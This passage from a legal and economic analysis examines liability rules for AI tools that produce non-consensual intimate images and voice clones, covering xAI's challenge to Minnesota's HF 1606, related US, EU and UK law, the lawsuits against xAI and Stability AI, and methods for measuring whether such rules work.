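xAI objects that Minnesota does not have to prove that a company knew about an abusive picture or intended anyone to make it. The most helpful precedent for xAI is *Smith v. California*, from 1959, about a Los Angeles bookseller who had an obscene book in his shop. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him without proving that he knew what was in it. Otherwise booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well. This is the over-blocking that Hamdani later described, treated as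 a constitutional problem.

In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which makes that law a safer model than HF 1606. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the earlier law passed *strict scrutiny*, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the earlier law dealt with consent, knowledge, intent and protected speech. She calls HF 1606 "ridiculously unconstitutional" because it leaves them out.

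The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that the law regulates a tool, not speech. It compares the software to lock picks and argues that selling them is different from reading the books behind the lock. If the court agrees, the law faces an easier test and must only avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A weakness in this argument is that whether an image tool breaks Minnesota's law depends on what the picture shows, while a lock pick works the same way whatever is behind the door.

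The state has a better answer on knowledge. It argues that xAI evidently can identify and count illegal uses, so the company can't deliberately avoid knowing about them. Unlike a bookseller, who can't read every book before opening his shop, Grok receives every request, and software can check every picture before the user sees it. But this supports a duty to check more than liability for every illegal picture that a careful check misses.

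The two sides also disagree about satire. xAI's example is a generated picture of two politicians, Chris Christie and JB Pritzker, as sumo wrestlers. The state says the law exempts parody because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But the test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, not whether they would believe that the wrestling match took place, so an obviously absurd picture with a convincing body might still break the law.

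James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, first told Indicator that xAI had some valid points and that Minnesota had a plausible reply. Later that day he wrote that the more he read, the stronger xAI's arguments seemed.

Recklessness, or consciously ignoring a substantial risk, could be a compromise. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about criminal threats, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment required proof of recklessness but nothing more demanding. A similar rule for image services would cover a company that ignored its staff's warnings, as xAI reportedly did, but not one whose well-tested filter missed a picture. The rule would be easier to defend in court than strict liability, although a victim would need the company's internal documents to prove recklessness.

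### Purpose tests in Tennessee and Congress

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection of people's likenesses to their voices. It also makes someone liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The word "function" could let a plaintiff rely on how people use a tool, even if its maker advertised it for something innocent.

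The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar federal right. It would cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, products with little other commercial use, and products marketed for that purpose. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

An adapter trained on one actress's face would probably fall under both the Tennessee law and the federal bill. A nudification app might well fall under the Tennessee law, but the federal bill covers only tools designed to replicate a specifically identified person, and the app's operator could argue that it works on anyone. A general voice-cloning service would probably fall under neither, since most of its customers may well have permission, although organised fraudsters can use it too.

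A purpose test protects a programmer who publishes a general tool with open weights and can't predict what strangers will do with it. It also protects Stability AI's early releases, even though their training data contained pornography. The test is therefore a good way to remove tools that hardly anyone uses lawfully, but it gives the developer of a general model no reason to make it safer.

### The European and British rules

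The European Union added a ban on nudification tools to its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that providers put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. It therefore covers a general service like Grok, which a test based only on intended purpose might miss. Unlike Minnesota's law, the ban takes account of both consent and the provider's precautions.

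The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that fall under its prohibitions. Someone who wraps a model in a nudification app has clearly made a system, but a developer that published only the weights can reasonably argue that it has not, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system.

Britain has relied more on a tool's purpose, and treats tools built for abuse as a criminal matter. In January 2026 the government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to make intimate images without consent. The bill already contained an offence for AI tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Lawful general services that people misuse come under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom opened its investigation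 of X under that act.

### Section 230 and *Cox v. Sony*

Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but it does not protect anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating the material. A hosted image model turns a photograph and a sentence into a new picture, so its developer probably helped to create the result. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that developers are not protected, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same about AI-generated text at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. But the Court has not decided the question, and a developer can still argue that its tool is neutral and that the user chose the victim and the pose.

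Section 230 should matter less for an open-weight developer, because a claim that the file it published was defective concerns the developer's own work and not a user's post. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues still expect Section 230 to be one of the main legal challenges when someone else has altered released code. A model host has a much better claim to protection, since it stores files that other people made. HF 1606 leaves Section 230 unchanged, so hosts could rely on it in Minnesota too.

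Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property claims. For this reason, the NO FAKES bill would classify its new right as intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state intellectual property law, so whether Section 230 applies to claims under state laws such as the ELVIS Act varies by region.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement. A jury had awarded Sony Music and other record companies $1 billion because Cox, an internet provider, kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a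 service tailored to it.

The decision concerns copyright, so it doesn't control a claim about a fake nude. But a judge deciding when a toolmaker is liable for what its users do may borrow the reasoning, and a general image model is not tailored to abuse. Borrowing it would favour a purpose standard over a knowledge standard wherever courts make the rule themselves. It would not help a developer if the court found that the developer itself had made the picture, and a legislature could still impose a duty directly.

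Minnesota cited the earlier *Grokster* decision to argue that suing a distributor may be the only practical way to stop illegal use of a popular product. The Supreme Court recognised that problem but made distributors liable only if they promoted infringement. *Grokster* therefore supports the state's reason for choosing developers more than it supports strict liability.

### How large the penalty should be

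Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can separately claim up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 pictures would cost a company $50 billion. A court could impose far less than this maximum. The law doesn't specify whether downloading an app and using it once counts as one violation or two.

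A provider that earns $0.05 from a picture and expects to pay the full $500,000 if it is abused will refuse any request with a risk of abuse above 0.05 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 10 million. In the earlier over-blocking example, refusing benefited society only when the risk was above 200 in a million. The table shows how the provider's threshold changes with how often the state collects the full amount.

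| Violations that lead to the full penalty | Expected penalty per abusive picture | Risk above which the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All | $500,000 | 0.1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | $50,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $250 | 200 in a million |

The maximum penalty would therefore lead companies to block about the right amount if the state collected it for 1 violation in 2,000 and victims never sued. A company can't count on such light enforcement when it sets its filters, particularly in the first months of a new law, so it makes sense to plan for stricter enforcement.

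Auditors and underwriters (banks that sell a company's new shares to investors) have the same problem on a larger scale, because a client's fraud can cost investors thousands of times their fee. The US Securities Act of 1933 can make them liable for false statements in the documents for a share sale, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. An underwriter's liability is also generally limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote.

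In 2001 the legal scholar Frank Partnoy proposed removing the defence, because gatekeepers could use it to argue about procedures instead of preventing fraud. Gatekeepers would be strictly liable, but each could agree in advance to bear only a stated percentage of what its client owed investors. John Coffee, another legal scholar, worried that even a modest share of the liability for a huge fraud could bankrupt one of the few large auditors left. In 2004 he proposed capping a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client.

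For example, an auditor might earn $2 million a year from a client whose fraud costs investors $1 billion. The auditor would owe $50 million under Partnoy's proposal if it had agreed to bear 5% of the losses, and $20 million under Coffee's if the cap were ten times its annual revenue from the client. Either sum is large enough to make the auditor careful about that client, but a big firm could survive paying it.

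Coffee's cap is hard to apply to an image service. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in $120 a year, so a cap of ten times annual revenue is $1,200. That may be too high if the subscriber makes one abusive picture, since the right penalty in the example was $250. If the subscriber makes 500, the cap comes to only $2.40 a picture. For a free user or a model the developer gives away, the cap is zero.

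A cap based on the whole product has a different flaw, because a developer that reaches it pays nothing for further abuse that year. If an image tool earns $100 million a year, the law limits its damages to 10% of that, and each abusive picture carries damages of $10,000, the developer reaches the cap after 1,000 pictures. Auditors are less likely to have this problem because their worst failures usually involve one client and one very large loss, while image services cause many small losses.

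The European Union's AI Act ties its maximum fines to a company's size. For prohibited practices, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A large company can't treat such a fine as a minor expense, and the fine is less likely to ruin a start-up. The regulator can also consider how serious the violation was and fine a company that ignored the problem much more than one whose filter occasionally failed.

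The size of the penalty matters less if the law includes a clear safe harbour. If a developer owes nothing once it has taken the required precautions, it has no reason to block more than those precautions require, even if the penalty for skipping them is $500,000. Minnesota's law has a high penalty and no safe harbour, which is the combination most likely to cause over-blocking.

A safe harbour can also reward precautions that don't work. When students tested Speechify's consent check, it accepted a recording that didn't match the script, yet a rule that merely required a consent check would have protected the company. A better rule would make protection depend on results, such as how often independent testers can get a forbidden picture or an unauthorised voice clone, and would also limit wrongful refusals.

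## Applying the questions to four kinds of release

The victims' class action involves two of the four cases, xAI's hosted image editor and Stability AI's open-weight image models. The other two are a hosted voice-cloning service and an adapter or app made for nudification.

### A hosted image editor

Penalties on users have not deterred this abuse, and market pressure has been unreliable even at the more careful companies. Michigan Public reports that making fake intimate pictures became much more mainstream in 2025, when updates to image tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI let users strip people down to bikinis. By July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini".

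These companies can block most of the abuse, as OpenAI's tests and xAI's restrictions on X showed. The loss to lawful users also looks small, since OpenAI's 2025 system wrongly refused under 1% of acceptable requests in a test that resembled ordinary use.

The leakage rate is much less certain. Jane Doe 4's lawyer told NPR that, according to the police, her stepfather chose Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models. If so, the other companies' refusals only led him to use the most permissive large service. A duty on every hosted editor would have removed that option, but a man willing to make 7,000 images might have learned to run a model at home.

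This evidence supports a duty to refuse sexual edits of real people's photographs. A developer should have a safe harbour if independent testers find that it misses little abuse and wrongly refuses few lawful requests. Strict liability for the abusive pictures that still get through would mostly encourage over-blocking. This conclusion would change if nearly all the refused users went to worse suppliers.

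### Which input decides the result

The net benefit of such a duty is the harm it prevents, minus the lawful use it destroys and the cost of complying:

Net benefit = *A* × *b* × (1 − *r* × *k*) × *h* − *N* × *f* × *v* − *C*

*A* is the number of abusive pictures people would make with the covered services in a year, and *h* is the harm each one does. *N* is the number of lawful requests, *f* is the added share of those requests that the services wrongly refuse, and *v* is the value lost with each refusal. *C* is the cost of compliance. The other letters mean the same as in the leakage formula.

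All the figures here are illustrative. *A* is 600,000, *h* is $10,000, *N* is 5 billion and *v* is $1.60. The last column shows the result when one input is favourable and the others in the table are unfavourable.

| Input | Unfavourable | Favourable | Net benefit if only this input is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse blocked (*b*) | 70% | 95% | −$53 million |
| Leakage rate (*r*) | 90% | 30% | $2,704 million |
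| Relative harm of a moved picture (*k*) | 1.1 | 1 | $310 million |
| Added wrongful refusals (*f*) | 1% | 0.1% | $4 million |
| Compliance cost (*C*) | $30 million | $10 million | −$48 million |

If every input is unfavourable, the services block 420,000 pictures, but so many of these are made through slightly worse suppliers instead that the net reduction in harm is equivalent to preventing only 4,200 pictures, or $42 million. Wrongful refusals cost $80 million and compliance costs $30 million, so the rule produces a net loss of $68 million. If every input is favourable, it produces a net gain of $3,972 million.

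The leakage rate matters most whether the other inputs are favourable or unfavourable. If they are favourable, raising it from 30% to 90% reduces the benefit by about $3.4 billion, but the rule remains worthwhile. If they are unfavourable, the rule breaks even at a leakage rate of about 89%.

That threshold depends on the value placed on a victim's injury, which no experiment can determine. The break-even leakage rate falls to 67% if the harm per picture is $1,000 instead of $10,000.

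### What the victims allege against xAI

The Tennessee teenagers' *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) made 13 claims against xAI in March. Three rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography crimes sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. These claims treat xAI as a primary wrongdoer that knowingly produced, distributed and possessed the images. The negligence and design-defect claims are closer to gatekeeper liability, because they depend on what safeguards could have prevented.

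The fixed sum could make the Masha's Law claims very expensive. The lawyers expect the class to include at least thousands of people, and 2,000 people at $150,000 each could claim $300 million. The lawyers describe the sum as "per victim" in one place and "per violation" in another. If a court counted each of the 7,000 images of Jane Doe 4 as a violation, she alone could claim more than $1 billion.

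The lawyers also allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards against sexual content, but their own evidence makes this doubtful. They count written instructions to the model as a standard safeguard, and they cite an instruction to Grok not to create child sexual abuse material. They also quote an instruction that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage, which is better evidence of carelessness than the broader allegation.

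A hosted service can check each finished picture for nudity and for a child's appearance. Another allegation, that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual pictures of adults from making them of children, is therefore too strong for hosted services. It is closer to the truth for open weights, because the user can switch such a check off.

In March the lawyers alleged that the Tennessee app was a "middleman" that bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers made the pictures. They alleged much of this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't yet have direct proof. They pointed to a service that xAI launched on 28 January 2026 to let other businesses build on its image tools. But police had arrested the young man in December, so the launch doesn't show that his app had access to Grok, though xAI may have supplied app makers earlier.

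The July amendment, which attributes the app's pictures to Stability AI's tools, makes this link less certain. It also gives the case against xAI a firmer basis, because Jane Does 4 and 5 allege that men used Grok itself to alter their childhood photographs. According to Lieff Cabraser, the man in Jane Doe 5's case was a classmate's relative and used a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. If these allegations are true, xAI received both photographs and could have refused the requests.

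### xAI's defences and the rulings so far

xAI puts the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first case of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Musk had said in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. Suing a user is compatible with holding xAI liable as well, since a company that pays a victim could try to recover the money from him.

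Section 230 is another likely defence. The American Bazaar's *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that a judge relied on it in July to dismiss a suit about material on Apple's iCloud storage service. That ruling would help a model host more than it would help xAI, because iCloud only stores users' files.

The reported rulings come from a separate class action, filed in January by people depicted in Grok's pictures. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists design defects, negligence and public nuisance among the suit's claims. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings.

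xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs had accepted the terms by clicking a "Got it" button, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user at all. She says her father altered pictures of her as a child. Terms of service are a weak defence against victims like her, who never agreed to them.

In July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

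On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over Grok's sexual images, suing SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The deception claim avoids much of the argument about prevention, because a state can prove that a statement was false without proving that a filter would have worked. By itself, though, it would encourage other developers to make fewer safety promises rather than block more content.

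### The August suit over training data

A woman whose abuser filmed her as a small child sued xAI in August. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports her allegations that the company trained Grok on real abuse material, including images of her, and that Grok has generated new ones. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* also reports an allegation that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training data.

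Under her theory, xAI is a primary wrongdoer before any user types a prompt. If the company copied unlawful images, it doesn't matter whether a filter would have stopped a user or whether that user could have gone to a rival. She therefore doesn't have to prove anything about leakage for the training claim.

She does have to prove what xAI used for training. Her lawyers point out that Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material, so abuse images on X probably ended up in the training data. They also allege that known hashes of her images have appeared in Grok's deepfakes. A newly generated picture would normally have a different hash, so a match would be better evidence that someone had posted the original or a near copy than that Grok had learned from it. xAI's training records would be much stronger evidence.

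### A hosted voice-cloning service

The most useful precaution a voice-cloning company can take is to check that the speaker agreed to be cloned, although existing checks did badly in tests. The duty to check should cover every company that sells voice cloning, because organised fraudsters can switch suppliers.

A good check may still be worthwhile because it burdens honest customers very little. Suppose 100,000 customers each lose $1 worth of time to the check, and 500 people who can't speak need a manual review that costs $100 each. The total cost is $150,000, and preventing eight frauds of $20,000 each would save more than that. At a leakage rate of 95%, the check would have to block 160 attempts to prevent those eight frauds.

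The standard should be negligence, with a safe harbour for checks that independent testers can't easily defeat and a requirement to offer the manual review. A company should also have to act when it has reason to know that an account is producing scam calls. The case for a consent check would weaken if most voice scams turned out to use stock voices or human callers, or if a free downloadable program cloned voices equally well.

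The Consumer Federation of America's draft complaint about Speechify is the closest parallel to the suits against xAI, but it is only a request for enforcement.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors alleged that Lovo had obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their federal claims but let claims under state privacy and consumer protection law continue. Because the actors accuse Lovo itself of misusing their voices, they don't need to show that it could have stopped a customer from doing so.

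After the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The consultant was the primary wrongdoer and the phone company was a gatekeeper, but neither had built the voice-cloning tool.

### An open-weight image model

Existing safeguards do little against someone who deliberately retrains an open-weight model, and for still images the leakage rate is probably close to 1. But some precautions, such as filtering the training data, are fairly cheap and help a little.

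Suppose again that people would make 600,000 abusive pictures with the model, each doing $10,000 of harm. Suppose also that 20 million lawful users each value the model at $20. The table compares adding safeguards with withholding the model. These figures are also illustrative.

| Developer's choice | Share blocked | Leakage rate | Harm prevented | Lawful value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add cheap safeguards | 20% | 95% | $60 million | Little |
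| Withhold the model | 100% | 95% | $300 million | $400 million |
| Withhold the model | 100% | 90% | $600 million | $400 million |

The safeguards are worth having even though they prevent only 1% of the abuse. Withholding the model is worthwhile if leakage is 90% but a mistake if it is 95%, and current evidence is far too rough to tell those rates apart.

A negligence standard, judged as of the time of release, fits this case best. The developer should be liable if it left out an affordable precaution or never tested whether its safeguards still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. Strict liability would push the developer to withhold models that do more good than harm.

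A stricter duty would make sense for a model with a dangerous ability that no older model can match, such as making much more convincing video from a single photograph. It would also make sense if researchers found a safeguard that survived deliberate retraining.

### What Stability AI could dispute

The plaintiffs object to the looser limits after Stable Diffusion 2, and they also allege that Stability AI trained early versions on data it knew contained child sexual abuse material. A 2023 Stanford study cited by CyberScoop found such material in the underlying dataset. But Stability AI released the first version in 2022, so the study alone can't show what the company knew then.

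Even if the plaintiffs prove carelessness, they still have to connect it to their pictures. They need to show which version of the model the app used, because the versions had different training data and protections. Stability AI could then argue that the app maker would have restored any missing ability by fine-tuning, or would have built the app on somebody else's model.

This argument matters more in a lawsuit than in a legislature. An American civil plaintiff usually has to show that her account is more likely true than not. If a hosted service's filter would block 95% of abusive requests and 30% of the blocked users would succeed elsewhere, the chance that it would have prevented a particular picture is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. For the open-weight safeguards in the table, the chance is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. A legislature can still require those safeguards because it adds up the benefit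 across all victims, but a single victim would struggle to win a case with a 1% chance of prevention.

The plaintiffs have two possible answers, one of which is legal. In *Defective by Design?*, Baldocchi discusses a similar claim by the influencer Ashley St. Clair against xAI and explains that a plaintiff must show that the defective design was a "substantial factor" in her injury. A court might accept that a model that generated most of the picture was a substantial factor, even if the app maker could have found another model.

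The other answer is that Stability AI made one of the substitutes itself, since many people who avoided version 2 could keep using version 1. The company shouldn't be able to excuse a careless release by pointing to an earlier careless release of its own. This makes the first release the plaintiffs' best target. Stability AI has a better argument about its later models if it can show that the app maker would have chosen a rival's model.

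### An adapter or app made for nudification

The operator of a nudification app can stop all the abuse on its service by closing it. Many customers will move to another site, but lawful users will lose almost nothing. If a closure blocks 100,000 fakes and 95% of them reappear elsewhere, it still prevents 5,000. At $10,000 of harm per fake, the closure prevents $50 million of harm. If lawful users lose 1,000 pictures worth $2 each, their total loss is $2,000.

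A high leakage rate is therefore a poor reason to spare these operators from liability. Leakage would matter if customers moved to something worse, because at 95% leakage the benefit disappears once each picture made elsewhere does about 5% more harm. But moving from one such site to another probably changes the harm very little.

A ban based on the tool's purpose, with full damages and no defence for taking precautions, is the right standard here. The operators' advertising will often prove the purpose. San Francisco's *Second Amended Complaint* quotes a promise that users could "see anyone naked". Because many operators are abroad or hide their names, payment firms and model hosts should also have to act on verified complaints.

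Adapters need more care. An adapter trained to add nudity to any photograph is easy to classify, but one that reproduces an actress's face could be used for satire or pornography. A host could require proof of the actress's consent, but that would also block some satire.

The answer would change for an app with substantial lawful use. An operator might add background removal and portrait retouching to disguise its main business, so a court should look at what customers request as well as how the app is advertised. If most requests are lawful, the duty for hosted editors is more suitable.

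### How to judge a rule after it takes effect

A legislature should arrange to measure the abuse before its rule takes effect, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the baseline afterwards. Researchers could count fakes in random samples of public posts and send the same test requests to each service every month. To measure private use, they would need figures from the companies or rough substitutes such as visits to nudification sites.

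Researchers also need a comparison, since abuse may rise or fall for other reasons. Minnesota's nudification law is useful here because it took effect in August and a court suspended it in October. They could compare Minnesota with a neighbouring state before, during and after those two months. The table shows the method with invented monthly counts.

| Source of the fakes | Before | After | Change |
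|---|---|---|---|
| Covered services, state with the rule | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Covered services, comparison state | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Other suppliers, state with the rule | 500 | 700 | +200 |
| Other suppliers, comparison state | 500 | 520 | +20 |

The covered services made 400 fewer fakes a month, but 100 of those would probably have disappeared anyway, so the rule's effect on these services was a reduction of 300. Other suppliers made 180 more than they would have without the rule. The leakage rate is therefore 180 out of 300, or 60%, and the rule prevented 120 fakes a month overall. A study that counted only the covered services would have reported a reduction of 400.

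The comparison fails if a company changes its product everywhere at once, or if users disguise their location. In either case, researchers could compare covered services with similar ones outside the rule. They should track adapter downloads as well as web traffic, because people who run models at home won't appear in the traffic data.

An audit of wrongful refusals should run at the same time. Testers could submit lawful requests, such as a political cartoon or a medical illustration, from both states, and reviewers could judge a random sample of real refusals. The samples have to be large. If wrongful refusals doubled from 1% to 2%, a set of 1,000 requests would produce about 10 wrongful refusals before and 20 after, a difference that could be chance. With 10,000 requests, the figures would be about 100 and 200, which would be unlikely to be chance. The testers should keep their prompts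 secret and replace them regularly, so that developers can't adjust their filters to pass the audit.

Victim reports are a poor measure of abuse because many victims don't know about the pictures. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Jane Doe 1 found out from an anonymous Instagram message, and Jane Does 2 and 3 found out in February 2026 through an investigation that had led to an arrest in December. A new law can also encourage more victims to come forward. If victims report 10% of 1,000 fakes before a law and 25% of 600 fakes afterwards, reports rise from 100 to 150 even though the number of fakes falls by 40%.

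Companies' reports to the authorities have a similar problem. A rise in reports may mean more abuse or better detection, and some reports are of little use. Lieff Cabraser says the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children found that the police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the reports left out information about the user. The center has noted that the law did not require companies to include enough detail. A regulator should therefore count the reports investigators can use, and a legislature could require companies to supply the user's account and internet address.

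The law should set a date for review, perhaps two years after it takes effect, and specify which results would lead to a change. A high leakage rate to a few identifiable suppliers would be a reason to extend the duty to them. If most of the misuse has moved to models run on home computers, extending the duty would achieve little, and the legislature should consider whether the remaining benefit justifies the refusals.
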